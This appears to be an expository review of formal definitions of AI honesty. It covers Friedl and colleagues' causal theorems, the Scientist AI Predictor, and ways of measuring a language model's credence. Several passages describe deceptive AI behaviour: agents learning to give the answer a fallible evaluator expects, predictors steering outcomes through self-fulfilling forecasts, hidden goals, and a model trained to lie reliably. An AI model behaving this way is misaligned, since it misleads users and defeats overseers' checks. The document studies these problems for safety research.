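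The diagram comes in two versions. The true model, M*, describes how the weather and the measurements really behave, and the agent's model, M^A, describes how the agent takes them to behave. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y. It is honest if no other value is more probable in the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. In symbols, the answer y is honest if and only if, for every possible value ŷ,

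$$P_{M^A}(Y=y\mid \text{observations})\ \ge\ P_{M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid \text{observations}).$$

The formula has no term for a hearer or an intention. Under it, an answer to a yes-or-no question is dishonest exactly when the agent's credence in that answer is below 0.5, which is also Marsili's cut-off for insincerity.

### Two mistaken referees

Friedl and colleagues use two football referees to show how an honest answer can be false. The first has to decide whether a player was offside, and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. They tell him the player was offside and he rules accordingly, but this is one of their rare mistakes. His model of the situation was accurate, but his information wasn't good enough, and nobody in his position could have done better.

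The second referee has perfect linesmen but believes someone has bribed them. His model has no arrow from the player's position to the linesmen's report, so the report doesn't affect his credence. Suppose he thought, from where he stood, that the player was 60% likely to be offside. When the linesmen report that the player was onside, his credence stays at 60% and he disallows the goal. In the true model, the report makes the probability of offside zero. The referee's ruling is false because his model is wrong, but it is still honest.

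### Four readings of a question

An agent that isn't certain of the answer can take a question in several ways. Friedl and colleagues list four, choose the last, and remark that the others would require different definitions of honesty. Suppose a user asks how much rain will fall tomorrow, and the assistant gives a probability of 0.34 to none, 0.33 to 10 mm and 0.33 to 20 mm:

| What the assistant takes the question to ask | Honest answer |
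|---|---|
| Is there an amount that you believe will fall? | "No" |
| What is your credence in each amount? | "34% for none, 33% for 10 mm, 33% for 20 mm" |
| What amount do you expect on average? | "9.9 mm" |
| What is your best guess? | "None" |

The first reading requires a rule for when a credence is high enough to count as belief, and answering "no" assumes that 0.34 is too low. The second defines honesty as r = c for every value. The third makes sense only for quantities that one can average, and its honest answer may be an amount the assistant considers impossible, as it is here.

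On the chosen reading, the assistant is honest if it simply says "there will be no rain", even though it thinks rain is about twice as likely as not. Marsili's condition classes the same statement as insincere. The definition also lets an assistant contradict itself honestly. With a credence of 0.66 in some rain, it answers "none" when asked how much rain will fall and "yes" when asked whether it will rain, because each is its best guess among the options in that question. An assistant that said "I don't know" instead would not be honest, since the only possible answers are the values of the variable.

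None of this matters if both sides understand that the user wants a guess, as in a quiz. But users often take a flat statement as a sign of confidence, and the definition treats a 34% guess the same as a 99% conviction. Friedl and colleagues prefer flat answers to probabilities because flat answers are conceptually clearer and because language models mostly make ordinary assertions. The second reason supports having some standard for flat assertions, but it doesn't show that the most probable option is always fit to assert. A standard for assistants would need at least a minimum credence or a requirement to hedge.

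### When honest answers are also true

The referees went wrong because of poor information and a wrong model. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an agent has neither problem, its honest *policies* (rules for choosing an answer from the question and the observations) are exactly its truthful ones. They assume the following:

- Whatever the agent observes, one value of Y is the most likely in the true model, and that value is almost surely correct.
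- The agent's *regret*, the expected score it loses compared with the best possible policy, stays below some threshold under a wide range of changes to the environment.
- The agent's answer doesn't influence any of the variables that determine its score.
- Some change in the environment would change the best policy.

The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely tuned ones where a variable matters but never affects the best decision.

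*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) provides the main step by showing that one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the decisions of an agent that copes with enough changes. For example, an agent that minds carrying an umbrella on a dry day exactly as much as getting wet without one takes an umbrella when its credence in rain is above 0.5. We can tell it that a device will prevent any rain with probability λ, and raise λ until it leaves the umbrella at home. If it switches at λ = 0.375, then (1 − 0.375)c = 0.5, so its credence without the device was c = 0.8. An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the reconstruction less exact, but Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

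Friedl and colleagues sum these errors over all the variables that influence Y. The true model assigns the correct value a probability of 1. If the total error is below 0.5, the agent therefore assigns that value more than half of its credence, so its best guess is true.

Friedl and colleagues prove that the first assumption holds only if the observations determine the value of Y with probability 1, which makes it much stronger than it may appear. The first referee fails this condition, and so does any forecaster who can honestly say only "70%". The weather reporter meets it only if temperature, rainfall and wind speed leave no doubt about whether the sun was shining. Where the theorem applies, a sufficiently capable agent is nearly certain of the right answer, so the 34% guess can't arise. The capability condition is also demanding, because it covers changes to every variable in the environment,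 including those the agent can't observe. Even then, Richens and Everitt's result for perfectly optimal agents covers only variables that influence the score, so good performance doesn't guarantee that an agent's beliefs about anything else are correct.

Their method also requires knowing what the agent wants. If the umbrella agent minded getting wet three times as much as carrying an umbrella needlessly, it would take the umbrella whenever its credence was above 0.25. The same switch at λ = 0.375 would then imply a credence of 0.4 instead of 0.8. Training makes this requirement harder to meet, because an agent may learn a goal that its developers didn't intend.

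### Learning to please the evaluator

With a perfect evaluator, a point for each correct answer also rewards honesty, as it did when the assistant had to name the wettest of three towns. If an infallible video check reviewed the referees' decisions, even the one who wrongly suspects a bribe would do best to make the call he thinks most likely to be right. (Friedl and colleagues also cite Heinrich's theorem on the mode, but it doesn't apply to their discrete variables.)

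Real evaluators make mistakes, and it matters whether an agent can predict them. Suppose the weather reporter thinks it 80% likely that yesterday was cloudy. If the evaluator gets the weather wrong at random a tenth of the time, the answer "cloudy" earns a point with probability

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74,$$

so the honest answer is still best. Now suppose the evaluator judges sunshine by temperature, and yesterday was hot. If the reporter is 90% sure that the evaluator will conclude it was sunny, "sunny" earns a point with probability 0.9 and "cloudy" with probability 0.1.

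The first of two negative results generalises this case. If an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that maximises its training score is dishonest, because on some questions it gives the answer it expects the evaluator to give instead of its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*, their more general term for the human simulator. They count a policy as honest only if all its answers are honest, so one learnable mistake by the evaluator is enough to make the agent dishonest. The result therefore doesn't show how often the agent would answer dishonestly.

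A system that is slightly worse than optimal might still be honest if its mistakes are rare. Christiano and colleagues made the same argument informally in 2021, but thought imperfect data was a smaller obstacle than how systems generalise from it. They reasoned that if a system needs 10,000 examples to learn to answer honestly, it can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They also suggested penalising an answer only when a person judges it clearly worse than an alternative, and training other AI systems to point out how that person might be wrong.

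The second result is that a training method that depends only on behaviour can't *guarantee* honesty, even with perfect feedback, if the evaluator would make mistakes on some cases outside the training set. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. All the labels are right during training, but afterwards the agent sees code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. An agent that reports whether the code is correct and one that predicts the engineer's label would have scored the same in training, but they give different answers about this new code. If the developers' method doesn't favour either agent, it may produce the one that predicts the label.

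A reader's comment on *implications of automated ontology identification*, an earlier forum post, contains an argument with the same structure. If two possible situations produce the same labels but have different right answers for a new case, no method can extrapolate from those labels to the right answer in both.

This result is correct but weaker than the paper's title suggests. Friedl and colleagues assume that if two agents have equally good training scores, then for all the developers know, training could produce either. Given that assumption, the conclusion follows almost at once. It would hold even if 99 training runs in 100 produced an honest agent. Real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others, often simpler ones, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the two agents is more likely. Christiano and colleagues regarded this as the central open question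 and didn't think it hopeless.

Favouring the honest agent has proved difficult, though. One proposal was to reward systems whose answers vary more with their internal state, since a direct translator's answers would reflect differences that people can't see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A system could use its internal state as a source of random numbers, pick one of the situations that a human viewer would consider possible, and answer as if it were real. Its answers would vary widely without conveying what it knows.

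No direct reply to Friedl and colleagues seems to have appeared by October 2026, but two other papers from that summer are relevant. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to make an evaluator's mistakes less harmful by telling the model about them. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge users' answers to one-digit additions. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while wrongly accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, and each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, they told the model that the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all. The model's accuracy then averaged 74%, compared with 52% for models trained without these descriptions, although three of the nine training runs didn't show the effect.

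This result is encouraging, but the task was easier than the problem in the theorem. Whenever accepting a wrong answer earned less than 1 point, rejecting it already earned the most, so the model had examples of honesty being rewarded under the stricter evaluators and only had to continue the pattern. Nobody has comparable examples for questions that every available evaluator gets wrong.

The second paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), argues that a system that only makes predictions could be safe because it is honest. Friedl and colleagues maintain that their results cover such systems too. The paper acknowledges that critics consider eliciting latent knowledge a fundamental obstacle to any such argument. Its solution involves training the predictor on explicit statements about unobserved matters, but it acknowledges that nonverbal internal representations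 could contain beliefs that no such statement expresses.

### Paying for honesty and training for it

Friedl and colleagues explain that scoring rules don't solve the problem because they take the forecaster's goals as given and make an honest report the best way to achieve them only in one particular situation. They compare a scoring rule to a *Vickrey auction*, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. The auction works only because the auctioneer actually hands over the object, so nobody could learn a bidder's valuation this way by holding a pretend auction.

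When a language model is in use, its answers usually bring it no reward or penalty. Its developers want training to shape its goals so that it keeps answering honestly without such incentives. Even a perfectly designed training reward does not determine whether the model will have such goals.

Asking for probabilities instead of best guesses would not avoid the difficulty. Suppose developers use the Brier score to train models on questions they can check. One model might learn to report its credence that a statement is true, and another its credence that the evaluator will mark it as true. If the evaluator never makes a mistake in training, the two models give the same numbers there. On a question where the evaluator is predictably wrong, the first might report 5% and the second 95%. A strictly proper score guarantees that each model did best in training by reporting one of its own credences,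 but not that it will report the one users want.

### Shared concepts and perfect reasoning

The definition compares the probabilities an agent gives to the values of a variable Y, which presupposes that the agent's model contains Y. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the true one, and that questions refer to them unambiguously. Christiano and colleagues give a case where a mismatch would be harmless. A person thinks of a diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the system represents what is at each point in space. A simple rule converts one description into the other. But if nothing in the system's model corresponds to "the diamond", the definition has no probabilities to compare and doesn't settle which answers are honest. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It is large, because Christiano and colleagues consider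 finding the right translation a crucial part of the problem.

A second assumption is that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Suppose the weather reporter misreads a temperature of 10 degrees as 19, and sincerely answers that it was sunny. The definition uses the probability of sunshine given the actual observation, 10 degrees. If cloud is more likely than sunshine at 10 degrees in the reporter's model, the definition classes the reporter's answer as dishonest.

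Errors of reasoning cause the same problem. Friedl and colleagues assume that agents make the best possible use of their models. But an agent might know all the rules of a programming language and still overlook a bug when reading a piece of code. Its model and the code together imply that the code is incorrect, so the definition would count its sincere answer of "correct" as dishonest. Ordinarily we would call this an honest mistake, although neither referee made this kind of error.

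One could repair the definition by using the credences the agent actually reached, however badly it perceived or reasoned. This would distinguish honest mistakes from lies, but developers could no longer calculate the honest answer from the agent's model and its input. They would have to find out what the agent believed when it answered, assuming it has beliefs at all.

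## Honesty as approximating a Bayesian posterior

It may not be possible to find out what a system believed when it answered. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the Montréal nonprofit LawZero, gets around this by comparing the system's answers with a standard outside the system. The standard is a Bayesian *posterior*. One starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible account of how the world works, and updates it on a fixed body of data by Bayes' rule. If P₀ is the prior and Dₙ the data, the posterior for a statement y in a context x is

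$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,\,D_n).$$

LawZero hopes to build the *Scientist AI* around a *Predictor*, a neural network that takes a statement y and a context x in ordinary language and returns a probability Q(y | x). Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to be honest, meaning that it approximates the Bayesian posterior, and they explain "honest" as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". The prior, the data and the class of models under consideration determine its answers, and preferences about the effects of those answers play no part.

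Under this definition, the report r has to match the posterior probability instead of the system's credence c. The posterior depends only on the prior and the data. The definition also replaces the question of whether the speaker means to deceive with the question of whether anything in training could have selected the system for the effects of its answers. Neither criterion requires access to the system's beliefs. The drawback is that nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions of much interest.

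### Separating claims from facts

Ordinary language models learn to continue text, so a falsehood that people often write becomes a likely continuation. Bengio and colleagues would instead start by having a program *contextualise* the training data, turning each source into records of two kinds. A *factual observation* records a measured value, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society's false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a true record that its FAQ stated this in 2025. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio (2025) treats even claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

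A small example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose hail falls in one storm out of ten, and two sensational websites both report hail after last night's storm. Each reports hail 90% of the time when it fell and 60% of the time when it didn't, independently of the other. The posterior probability that hail fell is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9^2}{0.1\times0.9^2+0.9\times0.6^2}=\frac{0.081}{0.405}=0.2.$$

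The probability that a third website of this kind reports hail is

$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.6=0.66.$$

An honest Predictor gives 20% for "hail fell" and 66% for "the third website reported hail". A system that imitates what people say would in effect give 66% to someone who wanted the probability that hail fell.

The posterior also depends on how the sources are related. If the second website copied the first, its report adds no evidence and the posterior is 0.14. It would still be 0.14 if ten websites had copied the same report, but ten independent reports would raise it to about 0.86. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat, and argue that a model trained on contextualised data needn't agree. Bengio explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a group of people with a shared false belief may explain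 the claims better than a flat Earth would. This is right only if the Predictor has learned that the claims share a cause. Otherwise, it would count repetitions as new evidence, like the player in Trpin and colleagues' coin simulation.

Bengio and colleagues state what the contextualising program must do but don't supply one. Their examples suggest that facts will be hard to separate from communication acts. They give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although it is a conclusion from many measurements and they elsewhere class scientific theories as communication acts. Mistakes could have serious effects because the Predictor treats factual records as certain. If the program mislabelled one website's report as a measurement, the posterior for hail would jump from 0.2 to 1. To address this risk, they propose classifying doubtful records as communication acts, checking the data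 for suspicious observations, and having the system abstain more often where safety is at stake.

### Treating the truth of a claim as a latent variable

Few records outside science and mathematics would count as factual observations, so the Predictor might learn what people say about history or politics without learning to judge whether it is true. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues make the truth of each claim a *latent variable*, meaning that the Predictor has to infer it because the data don't contain it.

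A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes statements that could explain a record. If the record is that someone claimed x, one of the statements must be x itself. For the websites, the Explainer must propose "hail fell" and might add "reports of hail attract visitors". The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the statements explain the data.

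Bengio and colleagues expect factual explanations to be more probable than alternative explanations because facts usually come before the claims people make about them and one fact can explain many claims. A hailstorm would explain website reports, insurance claims and photographs of dented cars, whereas "websites like to report hail" would not explain the dents. The researchers present this expectation as an assumption to test, supported by a plausibility argument.

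The Explainer also lets the Predictor answer a question indirectly, by averaging over the Explainer's statements, as in the calculation of 66% above. If the Predictor's direct answer to the same question were 80%, its probabilities would be inconsistent, and at least one of them would differ from the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues require the training objective J to be zero when the Predictor's answers equal the posterior and positive otherwise, but they don't give a formula for it. This requirement resembles strict propriety, but a scoring rule compares a report with an outcome, and here one may never be available. The data can correct the probability of "hail fell" only indirectly, through the records that hail would explain and through consistency with other probabilities.

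### Training that ignores consequences

A forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts, and then even a strictly proper score can reward a harmful forecast. Suppose that publishing a 30% chance of a bank's failure would leave the chance at 30%, while publishing 95% would start a run on the bank and raise it to 95%. Both figures would be accurate once published. But if the developers used the Brier score to reward the Predictor for its accuracy after publication, its expected penalty would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the first figure and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second, so training would favour the second forecast even though publishing it would make the bank much more likely to fail.

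Bengio and colleagues therefore require *consequence-invariance*. Informally, the training process may not reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or what anyone expects or wants them to cause. Developers train it on fixed data and may not choose between saved versions by comparing how they performed after release. They may use records of what happened after a release only as ordinary data for training a later Predictor.

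The Predictor still learns to *predict* consequences. For instance, it should be able to estimate the chance that the bank fails if the published figure is 95%. During training, the developers ask it what would happen if various answers were published, but they don't reward it for choosing among them. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

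The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)$$

for every such swap and every question. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this property. A Predictor in training will usually lack it, so they require only that the training process treat a Predictor and its swapped version alike.

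In one of their examples, a counter moves one step left or right along a number line, and if the Predictor publishes a chance of a step to the right between 1/4 and 3/4, that becomes the true chance. The Predictor could steer the counter towards +10 by publishing 3/4 whenever the counter is below +10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, so no calibration test would reveal the steering. Swapping left and right would, because a consequence-invariant Predictor that gives 3/4 at +5 must give 1/4 at −5, but steering towards +10 requires 3/4 at both.

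Steering towards 0 passes the same test, since 3/4 on the left and 1/4 on the right are mirror images. Bengio and colleagues point out this limitation and note that a constant Predictor, such as one that always answers 50%, is also consequence-invariant, so the definition must also refer to the posterior.

Auditors could check the informal requirement by reading the training code, which is easier than establishing what a system intends. The formal requirement is hard to verify from behaviour. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between the two to future work.

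### Choosing a figure or withholding it

The Predictor always returns a probability, and a surrounding program decides whether to release it. The program withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold compared with withholding it. Suppose the Predictor estimates the chance of harm at 0.1% if the program withholds the answer and 0.3% if the program releases it. The log-odds rise by about 1.1, so with a threshold of 1 the program would withhold the answer. The program takes consequences into account using rules that people wrote and can audit.

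The program also has to choose which figure to publish when publication affects the outcome. Ideally, it chooses one that the Predictor would still give after taking that figure's publication into account. For the bank, both 30% and 95% qualify and are equally honest under the definition, so the program may choose the less harmful one.

Sometimes no published figure is consistent with how people react to it. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the published chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, and the actual chance then falls to 5%. If the published chance is lower, they crowd onto the road and the actual chance rises to 95%. Bengio and colleagues would let the program publish the figure that comes closest to being consistent, which is 50%. But once that figure is published, the Predictor's own estimate is only 5%. The Predictor has been honest, but drivers who take the published figure as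 its estimate are misinformed. Withholding the figure would avoid this.

### What the accuracy results claim

Bengio and colleagues reserve the words "theorem" and "proposition" for results they consider deductive, and use "claim" and "assumption" for the rest. The main results on accuracy are these:

| Subject | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | As training continues, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions people ask it | assumption |
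| Meaning | With enough data and computation, the Predictor understands statements as intended, or at least doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading | assumption |
| Confident errors | Cases where the Predictor is nearly certain and the posterior is not become vanishingly rare | proposition, proved from convergence |
| Observable statements whose truth follows from the data | With enough data and computation, the Predictor sorts them into true, false and unknown as the posterior would with unlimited data | proposition |
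| Uncertain or unobservable statements | The Predictor's answer can show whether the posterior lies in a given range, with a margin for error | informal claim, given convergence |

The result on confident errors follows directly from the convergence assumption. For one choice of cut-offs, the Predictor makes a confident error when it gives a probability above 95% and the posterior is below 90%, or when it gives a probability below 5% and the posterior is above 10%. Either error requires the two probabilities to differ by more than 0.05, and under the assumption, differences that large become vanishingly rare. The result covers only the kinds of question that people ask, and after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still make confident errors on some of them.

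"Observable" statements include those that someone could observe directly and those that follow from such observations. The proof of the proposition about them relies on another convergence assumption, that enough computation brings the Predictor to the posterior because the posterior is the objective's only minimum. Training can stop short of a minimum. The result also requires that the prior give some probability to a correct model of the world and that the data be informative enough.

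Most statements that interest people don't follow from any data with certainty. For example, nobody can directly observe whether a witness intended to deceive. But whether the posterior probability that he did lies between 0.15 and 0.25 is a definite mathematical question. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.03, an answer of 0.20 guarantees that the posterior is in this range, while an answer of 0.24 doesn't. Even a perfect result would establish only what the data support, not what the witness intended. The guarantee also requires a bound on the Predictor's error, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring that error to future work.

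### Honest but wrong

Because honesty is relative to a prior, two honest Predictors can disagree. With a prior of 0.1 for hail, the two website reports gave a posterior of 0.2. With a prior of 0.001, the same reports give about 0.002. More data would reduce the disagreement, but the Predictor with the lower prior would need eighteen independent reports to consider hail more likely than not, while the other would need six.

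A developer could exploit this by choosing a prior or a dataset that makes a convenient falsehood probable. The Predictor would then report its posterior faithfully and mislead everyone who relied on it, which is close to what *Truthful AI* calls strategic delusion. Bengio and colleagues recommend a broad prior that favours simple models of the world, and their guarantees don't cover deliberately biased priors and data. Honesty therefore depends partly on how people built the system, so an auditor would have to examine the prior and the data as well as the answers.

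The definition also allows for errors due to limited computing power. Suppose the posterior for hail is 0.2 but the Predictor answers 0.9. This may be an innocent approximation error, or training may have selected the Predictor for exaggerating bad weather because alarmed users return more often. Both cases have the same answer and the same posterior, so one can only tell them apart by knowing why training produced that answer. The definition therefore still raises the question of a speaker's purpose, but as a question about the system's history, which training records can at least help answer.

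### Knowledge that the system doesn't report

In the talk, Bengio acknowledged that a Scientist AI might know things and not tell us, but said it would not lie when highly confident. Users can trust it when it classifies a statement as true or false, at least in the limit of unlimited data and computation, but they can't tell whether an answer of "unknown" means it really doesn't know. He considers this enough for safety because an overseer can refuse any action that the system doesn't confidently judge to be safe.

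For other purposes it is a serious weakness. The forecaster who always says 50% would pass this test because he never makes a confident error, even though his reports don't match the posterior. The promise not to lie when confident is therefore weaker than the paper's definition of honesty. A doctor who asks whether a drug is dangerous wants to know what the system has worked out, and "unknown" doesn't help her if it has worked out the answer.

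Bengio and colleagues concede that some of the Predictor's beliefs might never appear in its statements. They argue, however, that a hidden goal would either show up in the Explainer's statements or require a coordinated pattern of false answers, which the training objective penalises. The first part of this argument applies when the Predictor averages over explanations, but not when it answers directly, because a direct answer comes without explanations.

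The second half relies on a theorem which says that, at any point in training,

$$\text{probability of a dangerous Predictor}\ \le\ C\times R.$$

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar values of the objective, and C limits how far training can increase that share. The proof is simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. To suggest the scale, Bengio and colleagues imagine a harm that requires 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A hidden goal would make such errors occur together. The argument also offers little protection against a single well-placed lie, because it concerns harms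 that need many coordinated errors.

A more basic problem is that "hail fell" may not keep its ordinary meaning inside the Predictor. It might come to mean something like "most people would conclude that hail fell", as it does in Christiano and colleagues' human simulator. When someone in the audience asked which part of the programme would be hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift. He had arguments that it wouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out. The main argument is that the same words occur in claims, measurements, translations and contradictions, and a distorted meaning would fit all of these together less well.

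This may make drift unlikely, but the formal results don't exclude it. By definition, a Predictor that has learned the distorted meaning doesn't match the posterior, so the ideal objective would penalise it. But developers would still have to build an objective that detects the difference from real data, which is the original problem. Bengio suggested testing whether the Predictor's statements match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. That could catch gross errors, but ordinary models learned their meanings from human text, so they might also subtly confuse what is true with what people believe.

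### Criticism and early tests

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, mentions two objections from critics. The approach may be less technically solid in practice than on paper, and it may arrive too late to matter because other AI systems are advancing so quickly. Only the first objection bears on the definition of honesty, because the approach depends heavily on the contextualising program, the training objective and the stability of meanings.

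Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes their argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. They propose tests such as asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something people say, and checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They want to train the Predictor from scratch because their guarantees assume contextualised data, but they think fine-tuning an existing language model could provide some evidence. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to early versions, since they wouldn't meet all its conditions, but he still expected them to be useful.

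Two papers from October 2026 test related abilities in ordinary language models. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether leading models obey the law of total probability when they infer a latent variable from evidence. In the hail example, this would mean asking a model directly how likely the third website is to report hail, then comparing its answer with the one implied by its probability of hail and its probabilities of a report with and without hail. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for combinations of bets that would exploit inconsistencies in a model's probabilities. It also measures how far the model's posterior is from the exact Bayesian answer, and whether the difference leads the model to design worse experiments.

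Poor results on such tests would not be direct evidence against the Scientist AI, because these models haven't had the training that LawZero proposes. Good results on the first would show that a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, but they could be consistent even if the model had a bad prior or interpreted "hail fell" as "people say that hail fell."

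## What counts as an AI system's knowledge state

Checking whether a report r matches a credence c requires measuring c. Researchers have tried to measure a language model's credence by the probability it gives to the words of an answer, how often it repeats the answer, the confidence it states, its internal activations, its decisions, and its past accuracy. These measures can differ enough that the same answer counts as honest by one measure and dishonest by another.

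In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses. The model's most likely answer is "BMW", which is false but could be an honest mistake, since BMW makes an engine called the B58.

### Word probabilities and repeated answers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability that the model will write exactly that answer. That probability was 0.761 for "BMW", 0.012 for "Volvo" and almost zero for "Volvo Buses".

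The model assigns these probabilities to strings of words, and several strings can make the same claim. "BMW Group" got only 0.001, although it means much the same as "BMW". Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the total by another number below 1. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities corrects for length, and raises "BMW" to 0.873 and "BMW Group" to 0.114. But the corrected figures for the six answers that Gekhman and colleagues list add up to 1.175, so they can't be the probabilities of six different things the model might write.

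In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. Their largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of these questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, so the good results depended partly on the format.

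Models further trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated until Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more even or more extreme. For example, a model that gives one of two options a probability of 0.95 at a temperature of 1 gives it 0.76 at 2.5. A developer can choose whichever temperature makes the model better calibrated, but that choice doesn't establish which probability was the model's credence.

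Another approach is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. At a temperature of 1, this estimates the same probabilities as before, so about 760 out of 1,000 answers to the Volvo question should be "BMW". An advantage of counting is that one can group answers by meaning and let the model reason before each answer.

A more serious weakness of both methods is that they measure how strongly the model tends to say something rather than how strongly it believes it. The model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice would give her the same wrong answer nearly every time, and by either method that answer would count as its firmest belief. A definition of honesty that used these figures for c would therefore classify any lie the system told reliably as honest.

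### Asking the model

Kadavath and colleagues also showed models a proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. They called the probability of the reply "True" *P(True)*. They tested this on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones better in larger models, and better when the model was first shown several of its other answers to the same question.

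On the Volvo question, P(True) was 0.980 for "Volvo Buses", 0.980 for "BMW Group", 0.941 for "BMW" and 0.926 for "Volvo". These can't all be a coherent speaker's credences, because if only one company makes the B58, the figures for "BMW" and "Volvo" should add up to at most 1, and they add up to 1.867. The model seems to give a high P(True) to almost any plausible manufacturer.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict their own chance of answering correctly, as in their trivia experiment, and called this prediction *P(IK)*, for "I know". P(IK) rose when they supplied a document containing relevant facts, as it should if a knowledge state includes whatever information the system has at the time. It was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. It also isn't the model's confidence in any particular answer, so we can't use it to check whether the answer "BMW" matches what the model thinks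 about BMW.

The simplest method is to ask for a number. Gekhman and colleagues tried several scales but dropped them because they performed poorly. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an odd result for GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. When it stated a confidence of at least 95 out of 100, it was right 72% of the time, and when it stated less, 71%. By that standard the numbers were worthless. But when the researchers asked it to think again, it kept 72% of its high-confidence answers and only 39% of the others. The numbers did say something about how firmly the model would stick to an answer, even though they said nothing about whether it was right. (Having just stated a low number may also have encouraged it to change its mind.)

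Using stated confidence as c is circular, because honesty then becomes agreement between what the model tells the user and what it tells the researcher. A model that exaggerates to users could exaggerate to researchers in the same way. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* warns that belief reports alone can't be trusted, because models sometimes make things up or lie.

### Reading the activations

While a model processes text, each stage of the computation produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is correct. If a model computes the correct answer but outputs a different one, researchers might be able to use a probe to find the correct answer in the activations.

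Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on other questions, most of which the model could answer. For the Volvo question, the probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW" at 0.024. The measures therefore give different verdicts on the answer "BMW". The table applies Marsili's comparative condition, which requires a credence of at least 0.5, and Friedl and colleagues' definition, which requires only a best guess.

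| Measure of credence | "BMW" | "Volvo Buses" | Does "BMW" pass Marsili's condition? | Is "BMW" the best guess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.761 | about 0 | yes | yes |
| Token probability, corrected for length | 0.873 | 0.001 | yes | yes |
| P(True) | 0.941 | 0.980 | yes | no |
| Probe | 0.024 | 0.465 | no | no |

Even the third row depends on whether we treat "BMW" and "BMW Group" as one answer. If we do, the combined answer ties with "Volvo Buses" and becomes a best guess. A model that gave the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", would be giving its best guess by the probe's figures, but it would still be insincere on Marsili's condition, since 0.465 is below 0.5.

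### Facts that models hold but don't state

The Volvo question is one of about 1,700 that Gekhman and colleagues used to look for *hidden knowledge*. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}.$$

The Volvo example has two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. K is 3/8 for token probability, 5/8 for P(True) and 8/8 for the probe. A model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher for some score based on its internal activations than for any score based on its output probabilities.

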